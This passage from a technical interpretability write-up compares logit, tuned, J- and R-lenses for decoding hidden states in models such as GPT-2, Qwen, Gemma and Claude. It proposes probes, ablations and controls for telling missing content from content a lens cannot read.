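The replication also tested tokens up to five positions ahead, where the J-lens should have an advantage. At layer 9 of the smaller model, the J-lens gave those tokens log-probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary gives each token a log-probability of -10.8 nats, and the logit lens must already be several nats below zero when predicting that far ahead. The J-lens was therefore probably worse than a uniform guess, concentrating its probability on the wrong tokens. In the larger model, the gap between the lenses grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to about 7.3 for the furthest. This gap was smaller than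 the smaller model's at every distance, although the write-up describes the result as a worsening with scale.

Four checks looked for a simpler explanation:

- **More data.** The first fit used 30 texts. Refitting on 150 left the result essentially unchanged.
- **Token frequency.** The final steps of GPT-2 add the same fixed term to every readout from either lens, and that term correlates with the logarithm of token frequency (r = 0.66). Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The J-lens still lost everywhere.
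- **Thresholding.** Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l seemed to help, with wins at 7 of 11 layers. But the lens then produced only nine different top tokens over the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Most of the surviving entries belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.
- **Skipped positions.** Leaving out the first 16 positions of each text when fitting J_l improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The J-lens still lost at every layer.

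In the frequency check, the rank of 40,992 is far worse than the 25,000 expected by chance, so the rest of the J-lens's readout must push the right tokens down. This could happen because the J-lens leaves out the constant, so J_l μ_l enters every readout with nothing to offset it. Subtracting the mean state μ_l before applying J_l would be a quick test.

The effect of skipping positions is also hard to attribute to massive activations alone. In GPT-2 these occur only at the first token, so leaving out 16 positions should already remove them, yet leaving out 32 further improved the rank almost fivefold. Gurnee and colleagues got no meaningful improvement from excluding early positions in Sonnet 4.5. The thresholding check also showed that filler tokens can produce good ranks, so the better ranks here don't mean much without a count of distinct top tokens.

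The replication covers only two small models from one family on which the logit lens works unusually well. It also doesn't test unspoken intermediate concepts, where the J-lens did best in Sonnet 4.5.

### Reproductions on Qwen and Gemma

Reproductions on newer models are more favourable. *JLence*, an open-source project, computed the J-lens for four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One of its prompts calls for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "Paris" ranked between 2 and 4 (counting from zero) by layers 7 to 13 of 28 under the J-lens, while the logit lens didn't find it until about layer 22. In the 7-billion-parameter version, "Paris" ranked between 11 and 61 under the J-lens by layers 8 to 10, but between 50,000 and 120,000 under the logit lens in the middle layers. In Gemma-2-9B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of 42, six layers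 before the logit lens did.

This is only one prompt, and the words "the city of" already make a city name likely. Other city names, such as "Rome" and "Venice", also appeared in the middle layers. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in the prompt would show how much the rank of "Paris" depends on the landmark.

JLence also measured how often each lens's top token matches the model's next token. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did as well as the J-lens or better. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens did better, matching at 10.7% of positions in layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. In Gemma-2-9B, the J-lens matched at 11–14% of positions in layers 19 to 26, compared with 6–8% for the logit lens, but the logit lens did better in the late layers. In the earliest layers, neither lens matched the model's prediction more than occasionally. JLence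 notes that the shallow layers are noisy with small sets of texts and that more text visibly helps.

In a smaller example, *J-Space* (2026) decodes "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B. The J-lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" appears in the logit lens only after layer 26. The gain is small, and all of it comes in the last 40% of the model. A separate replication on Qwen3.6-27B reproduced several of the original experiments with 25 texts. These results support the J-lens as a correction for middle layers but provide much less evidence about layers 0 to 5.

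### Why the model and the metric matter

| Model | Test | Better lens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unspoken concept, at any layer | J-lens |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Next-token distribution, most layers | Logit lens |
| GPT-2, 124M and 355M | Rank of the next token | Logit lens |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | "Paris" prompt | J-lens |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Top-token agreement, middle layers | Equal, or logit lens |
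| Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B | Top-token agreement, middle layers | J-lens |

The metric must explain part of the disagreement, because the winner changes within Sonnet 4.5 and within Qwen2.5-1.5B. In ordinary text, many next tokens are commas, word endings or words like "of", which have little effect on what follows. The J-lens averages over later positions, which should favour words like "Paris" that stay relevant for longer. If so, the J-lens should do relatively well where the next token is a content word and badly where it is punctuation. Scoring these two kinds of position separately would test this with existing lenses.

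The future positions seem to matter to the lens's success too. In the recipe tests on Sonnet 4.5, versions that used only the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens. That makes the failure on future tokens in GPT-2 more surprising, and the choice of metric can't fully explain it.

Model size is a second possible explanation, and it fits the reproductions from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B. Larger models do more unspoken reasoning, so there is more for the J-lens to find. GPT-2 probably can't answer most two-step questions. But size can't explain why the J-lens does better than the logit lens at next-token agreement in Qwen2.5-7B but worse in the much more capable Sonnet 4.5. The models also differ in their normalization, embeddings, outlier dimensions and training, and the experiments differ in how much text they used and which positions they skipped.

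A controlled comparison is now easy to run. The R-lens developers have published matched pairs of J- and R-lenses, and *jspace lenses* provides J-lenses for four Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B, fitted on 75 to 100 texts. For any of these models, we could score every lens at each layer on both unspoken concepts and next tokens, with and without subtracting the mean state. If subtracting the mean closes most of the gap on next tokens, the J-lens predicts them poorly mainly because it leaves out a constant. If the gap remains and the J-lens still finds more unspoken concepts, the two lenses decode different content from the same state.

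## How to tell missing content from unreadable content

The R-lens often produces sensible words where the J-lens produces noise. Its developers conclude that early layers clearly contain content that a lens can decode into words. That doesn't necessarily follow, because an early layer can lack a word like "basketball" in different ways.

In the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the layer 0 state at "Jordan" contains nothing about "Michael", so it doesn't identify the person. Once attention has brought in "Michael", the state identifies him, but the model may not have retrieved his sport yet. Until the model writes the sport into the state, the sport is missing, even though a powerful enough decoder could work it out from the name. The sport is unreadable only if the model has already written it into the state in a form that the lens can't decode.

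### What probes, interventions and lenses can show

A successful probe shows that a simple rule can extract the information from a state. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with its target. In their letter-counting study, Datta and colleagues ruled out one shortcut by never putting the same word in both the training and test sets, so their probes couldn't succeed by memorising that "apple" has two p's.

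They also found that probe accuracy depends on token position. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the count within a single token were more than 90% accurate in the first layers. Probes for the count in the whole word were highly accurate at the word's last token, but their accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Content that a lens fails to decode at the end of the prompt may therefore still be present at an earlier position in the same layer.

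An intervention changes a state while the model is running. If removing a direction harms the answer much more than removing a comparable one, the model uses that direction. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may use the direction for a task the experiment didn't test. Gurnee and colleagues gave their model sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and removed the J-lens direction for "France" between layers 38 and 54 on their scale of 0 to 100. The model could still name the country, but when asked for a country that the sentence did not describe, it wrongly gave the implied one about five times as often as before the removal.

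A lens shows whether a chosen map turns a state into a token, so it can fail even when the information is present and in use. Gurnee and colleagues removed a tense probe's components along the J-lens directions, and past-tense sentences still shifted the probe's output by about six standard deviations. But the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. In a related test, the model's next words had the right tense although "past" never appeared in the readout.

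These results come from layers where the J-lens usually works, so they don't reflect problems specific to early layers. A model can use a grammatical property without being about to name it, so a word the model is likely to say, such as "basketball", is a fairer target for a lens than a label such as "past".

### The Michael Jordan example

At the position of "Jordan", the R-lens returns "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens doesn't return it until layer 20. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, models probably process this name in two steps. First, the state at "Jordan" combines a signal for the current token with one indicating that the previous token was "Michael". Feed-forward networks then use this combination to add facts about him, including "Chicago" and "basketball". This happens before the model reaches "the sport of", so nothing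 yet indicates which fact will be needed.

If the R-lens is showing the result of this lookup, the lookup has at least begun by layer 4. But the lens could also return "basketball" when the state contains only the name.

#### What the probes measured

The R-lens developers used probes to estimate how early any lens could succeed. For each category, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish ten concepts, such as ten famous athletes, and found the earliest layer at which it was 99–100% accurate on a simple factual question. The R-lens consistently found its targets at earlier layers than the J-lens did, and much closer to the layer where the probes succeeded. The developers caution that this limit is crude. For landmarks, the R-lens succeeded before the probe reached the required accuracy.

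High accuracy from a probe trained on ten athletes shows that the hidden state identifies the athlete, but not that it contains the athlete's sport. At the surname's position, each athlete has a different embedding, and a linear classifier can usually separate ten such points in a space with thousands of dimensions, whatever their labels. The probe could therefore succeed at layer 0, and it could do just as well if we trained it on randomly assigned sports.

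A better probe would be trained to predict the sport from the names of several hundred athletes, then tested on athletes outside its training set. Datta and colleagues took this approach with words. If sports were assigned to the names at random, such a probe should do no better than chance on the new names. A name can also hint at the sport, because it can suggest a nationality and some sports are more popular in some countries. The probe should therefore also beat a classifier that receives only the embeddings of the name's tokens.

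#### How a lens can supply the association

The J-lens and R-lens summarise what later layers do to a state, and one of the things those layers do is look up facts. Suppose that one coordinate represents the name "Michael Jordan" and another represents "basketball". At layer 4 the state is (1, 0), so it contains the name but not the sport. In every context, later layers leave the name in place and add half of its value to the "basketball" coordinate:

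final name = name

final basketball = basketball + 0.5 × name

The logit lens gives "basketball" a score of 0 at layer 4. The J-lens gives it a score of 0.5 because it includes the later lookup step. If the other candidates score lower, the J-lens returns "basketball" before the lookup has happened. The readout correctly predicts what the model will do with the state, but it isn't a list of what the state already contains.

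*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives a reason to expect that the J-lens will read out little that the model has yet to compute. A regression onto later states learns what usually follows from a concept, including associations that the model computes afterwards. The J-lens instead uses a derivative, which measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, and such a change is too small to switch a nonlinear step on or off. On this account, the J-lens decodes the current state without any further processing.

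That argument is a good one for steps that a small change can't trigger, but it doesn't cover steps that already respond in proportion to the state, like the one in the example. Averaging should limit the problem for rare facts. Few of the texts used to fit a lens mention Michael Jordan, so a neuron that responds only to him would be off almost everywhere and would contribute little to the average derivative.

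The R-lens changes the slope of such neurons. When a neuron's input is well below zero, SiLU's slope is slightly negative, but the R-lens uses a positive one. Suppose such a neuron adds "basketball" when it detects the name. In a simple network without gates, a stronger name signal would slightly lower the score for "basketball" under the J-lens and raise it under the R-lens. In a gated network, the second signal can reverse this effect, and averaging may cancel it. So this is only a possible explanation for the gap between layers 4 and 20, but it makes a direct test more important.

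#### A control that separates the explanations

The most direct test would change the later layers instead of the lens. At the position of "Jordan", we can replace the output of every feed-forward network after layer 4 with its average over many athletes' names. This removes most of what those networks add about Jordan in particular.

If the model still answers "basketball", the layer 4 state already contained the sport in a form that the rest of the model could use. If the answer is wrong but becomes right when the replacement starts after layer 20, the answer depended on the networks between layers 4 and 20. The replacement could damage the model in other ways, so we should check that the model can still repeat the name.

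An easier test is to apply the same layer 4 R-lens to "Jordan" in a sentence about the river. If "basketball" ranks just as high there, the surname alone explains the readout. If its rank falls sharply, the readout depends on context, so the surname can't be the full explanation. The lens could still be converting the full name into the sport.

### Whether the model uses the R-lens directions

The R-lens developers also tested whether removing a lens direction harms the model's answers. They used 30 two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the country where sushi originated. At the second-to-last token of each prompt, they removed the state's component along the direction for the unspoken concept, "Japan" in this example. They did this with directions from the R-lens, J-lens and logit lens, in the first half of the layers and then in all layers. They sampled eight answers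 to each question before and after the removal, and a small language model judged whether the answers were correct.

In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing either of the other two directions. The difference was especially large in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the removal covered only the first half of the layers. The larger drop in accuracy is better evidence than a plausible readout, because removing a meaningless direction shouldn't selectively affect the answer.

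However, it doesn't show whether the direction represents the concept itself or something from which later layers derive it. In the two-coordinate example, the J-lens direction for "basketball" is (0.5, 1), because raising either coordinate raises the final score. Removing this direction from the state (1, 0) gives

(1, 0) − 0.4 × (0.5, 1) = (0.8, −0.4)

final basketball = −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0

The removal eliminates the answer even though the state contained only the name. The same could happen if an early state contains "sushi" and later layers derive "Japan" from it.

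The experiment also doesn't isolate the first few layers. The first half of a model usually includes layers where the J-lens already works, and those layers could account for the whole effect. Removing the direction only in layers 0 to 5 would be a stricter test. With 30 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 9 percentage points, so small differences between lenses could be due to chance.

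A useful control is to remove an equally large component along the direction for another country. Gurnee and colleagues used a control of this kind in the croissant experiment and found a much smaller effect. Without this control, an R-lens direction might seem important just because it has a large component in almost every state, which the model may use as a constant. Removing such a component would also impair answers to unrelated questions, so testing those questions would reveal the problem.

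Relevance propagation scores can disagree with the effect of actually removing what they score. You et al. compared such scores with leave-one-out tests, which remove one input at a time and measure the change in the output. The agreement improved significantly when they passed relevance only through the content that attention moves, and not through the softmax that sets the attention weights. For the J-lens, Gurnee et al. found that blocking derivatives through the attention weights can increase the effect of removing its directions. The R-lens leaves the derivative of attention unchanged, so a version that blocks these derivatives would be worth testing.

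### Causal tests of the tuned lens

A trained translator could rely on features that the model itself ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction that most affects the tuned lens's output when they replace the value along it with its mean. They then looked for the most influential direction at a right angle to it, and so on. Finally, they made the same replacements in the model itself and measured how much its output changed.

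In the results reported for layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to be the ones that most affected the model's output (Spearman's ρ = 0.89), and no direction strongly affected the lens while barely affecting the model. This suggests that the lens does not rely on irrelevant features at that depth. But layer 18 is three-quarters of the way through the model, so the result provides little evidence about the early layers.

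In a second experiment, Belrose and colleagues tested every layer of the 12-layer Pythia 160M. At each layer, they took the ten directions that most influenced the lens's output. One token at a time, they replaced the hidden state's components along these directions with those from a different text. They then compared the resulting change in the lens's output (the stimulus) with the change in the model's final output (the response).

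Their measure, stimulus-response alignment, works much like a cosine similarity between the lens's and the model's changes in log probability, with less weight on rare tokens. Suppose three tokens have equal weight and the lens's log probabilities change by (1, 0, −1). If the model's log probabilities change by (2, 0, −2), the alignment is 1, because the two sets of changes differ only in size. If they change by (0, 1, −1), the alignment is 0.5.

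Changes to a state affected the readout and the final output less similarly in early layers than in later ones, so an early readout is a poorer guide to how the model will use that state. This alignment between effects was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

Low alignment doesn't mean that content is missing, though. A translator can learn that "the" often follows "of", while the model combines "of" with "a bottle" and predicts "wine". Changing the state at "of" then affects the two outputs differently, even though both depend on it. An early state also has more layers after it, and their response to a change can depend on context in ways that no fixed map can reproduce.

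### An experiment with mixed country names

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a change in early processing without using a lens. They replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

mixed embedding = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

The input is country B at α = 0 and country A at α = 1. The experiment used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the mixed name. It recorded the state at that name in every layer for each value of α.

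To locate a mixed state between the two unmixed ones, they projected it onto the line that joins them:

share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share is 0 for country B and 1 for country A at every layer. In early layers, the share rose smoothly and roughly in proportion to α. From around layer 38 on the paper's scale, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply at a threshold α.

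They also examined the most ambiguous mixture for each pair. In early layers, the shares in individual sentences clustered near 0.5. In middle and late layers, they clustered near 0 and 1, so the state resembled one country in some sentences and the other in the rest.

The share is calculated from the states alone, so an error in the J-lens can't produce this pattern. Since the lens's own statistics also change at around layer 38, the experiment is evidence that the boundary reflects a real change in the model, not just an artefact of the method.

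The change is less abrupt than a single boundary suggests. It can also be measured by its width, the increase in α needed to move the share from 10% to 90%. If the share rose in proportion to α, the width would be 0.8. Gurnee and colleagues found that the width fell steeply between about layer 21 and layer 42.

A sharp switch doesn't require a special layer either, because many small steps of the same kind can produce one. Suppose every layer changes a share x to 3x² − 2x³, which moves it slightly towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A share of 0.40 becomes 0.35 after one layer, 0.28 after two and 0.03 after five.

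The experiment also doesn't show that early layers lack content. At layer 0, the state is the mixed embedding, so the share equals α exactly. If the next few layers mostly preserve the input, we would expect their response to be proportional too. The unmixed states identify the two countries at every layer. The early layers just don't seem to resolve a mixture firmly into one country, which ordinary text rarely requires because its embeddings aren't mixtures.

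The lens readouts fit this interpretation. When the input is unmixed, the J-lens begins to rank the country highly after the first few layers, but for the most ambiguous inputs it does so only from about layer 38. So the J-lens can decode some information before that boundary, at least about the current token.

### Using the model to describe its own states

Another approach is to put a hidden state into a new prompt and let the model continue the text. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues developed this into a general method in *Patchscopes* (2024). Kaplan and colleagues took the same approach when they asked Llama-2-7B to repeat a word from its hidden state.

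However, the model can add information that the inserted state lacks. If we insert the layer 4 state for "Jordan" at layer 4 of the prompt "X plays the sport of", the remaining layers can still look up the sport. A correct answer then shows only that the state identifies Jordan well enough for the lookup. If we insert the same state at layer 20, fewer layers remain to look up the sport, so a correct answer is stronger evidence that the state already contained it. A wrong answer at layer 20 is inconclusive, because the later layers may be unable to use a layer 4 state even if it contains the sport.

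The same caution applies to the layer-by-layer results of Busigin and Pinter (2026). They show when a state contains enough information for later layers to reconstruct a word, not when the state contains the finished word.

The oracle lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built for Claude Haiku 4.5, produces short phrases instead of single tokens. One model proposes phrases for a state, and a second model, already trained, turns each phrase into a vector. Training rewards the first model when a combination of these vectors closely reconstructs the state. On average, the phrases account for 31% of the variation in the states, after rescaling to give all directions comparable weight. In one example, the J-lens returned only the fragment "black", while the oracle lens produced a phrase about blackmail. But the published examples come from layer 67 on the scale of 0 to 100, so they don't show whether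 the method works in early layers.

The right answer can appear in early layers because of a fault in the decoding method. The template lens, a simpler method from the same paper, averages the states that occur just before a given word and uses the average to detect when the model is about to output that word. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes returns the final answer too early, before the intermediate concepts.

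### An order of checks for one unreadable layer

Each check below applies to one layer, one position and one target word, such as "basketball" at layer 4 of the Jordan prompt. Choosing the target before looking at the readout keeps us from picking whichever token in it looks sensible.

1. **Check the code and the target.** The logit lens should match the model's output at the last layer, and the model should answer the question correctly. If the lens fails, its readouts aren't evidence of anything. If the model gives the wrong answer, the content may be missing at every layer.

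2. **Look for the input token.** Decode the state with the input embedding matrix or a probe. If this recovers "Jordan", the state still identifies the current token. That explains an input-token readout, but the sport may also be present.

3. **Train a probe for the target.** Use athletes who weren't in the training set, and compare the result with a probe that receives only the token embeddings. If the first probe does clearly better, the state contains information about the sport beyond those embeddings. If it doesn't, there is no evidence of the sport in a linear form, although it could exist in a nonlinear one. Repeat the test at earlier positions, because attention may not have moved the information yet.

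4. **Apply the simple corrections.** Replace any very large coordinates, then shift and rescale the states to match the final layer's average. If the target's rank rises well above that of other sports, and does so only for the right athletes, the state held a usable signal that the plain lens missed. If nothing changes, a basis mismatch is still possible.

5. **Try the tuned lens, J-lens and R-lens.** If one of them finds the target, the state contains enough for that map to produce the word. The map may still be supplying the association, so test the same token in an unrelated context. If none of them finds it, the result counts against content in the forms these lenses can decode, but it can't prove that the content is missing.

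6. **Remove the target's direction at this layer only.** Compare the effect with that of removing an equally large component along another sport's direction. If the target's direction matters much more, the model uses it to produce the answer. If it doesn't, the model may have another copy of the information, or the question may not depend on it.

7. **Replace what later feed-forward networks add.** If the model still gives the right answer, it had probably already computed the content by this layer or at another position. Repeating the test with a state from another athlete at this position would distinguish these cases. If the answer depends on the later networks, and the state identifies Jordan but the probe finds no sport, the best conclusion is that the lookup hasn't finished.
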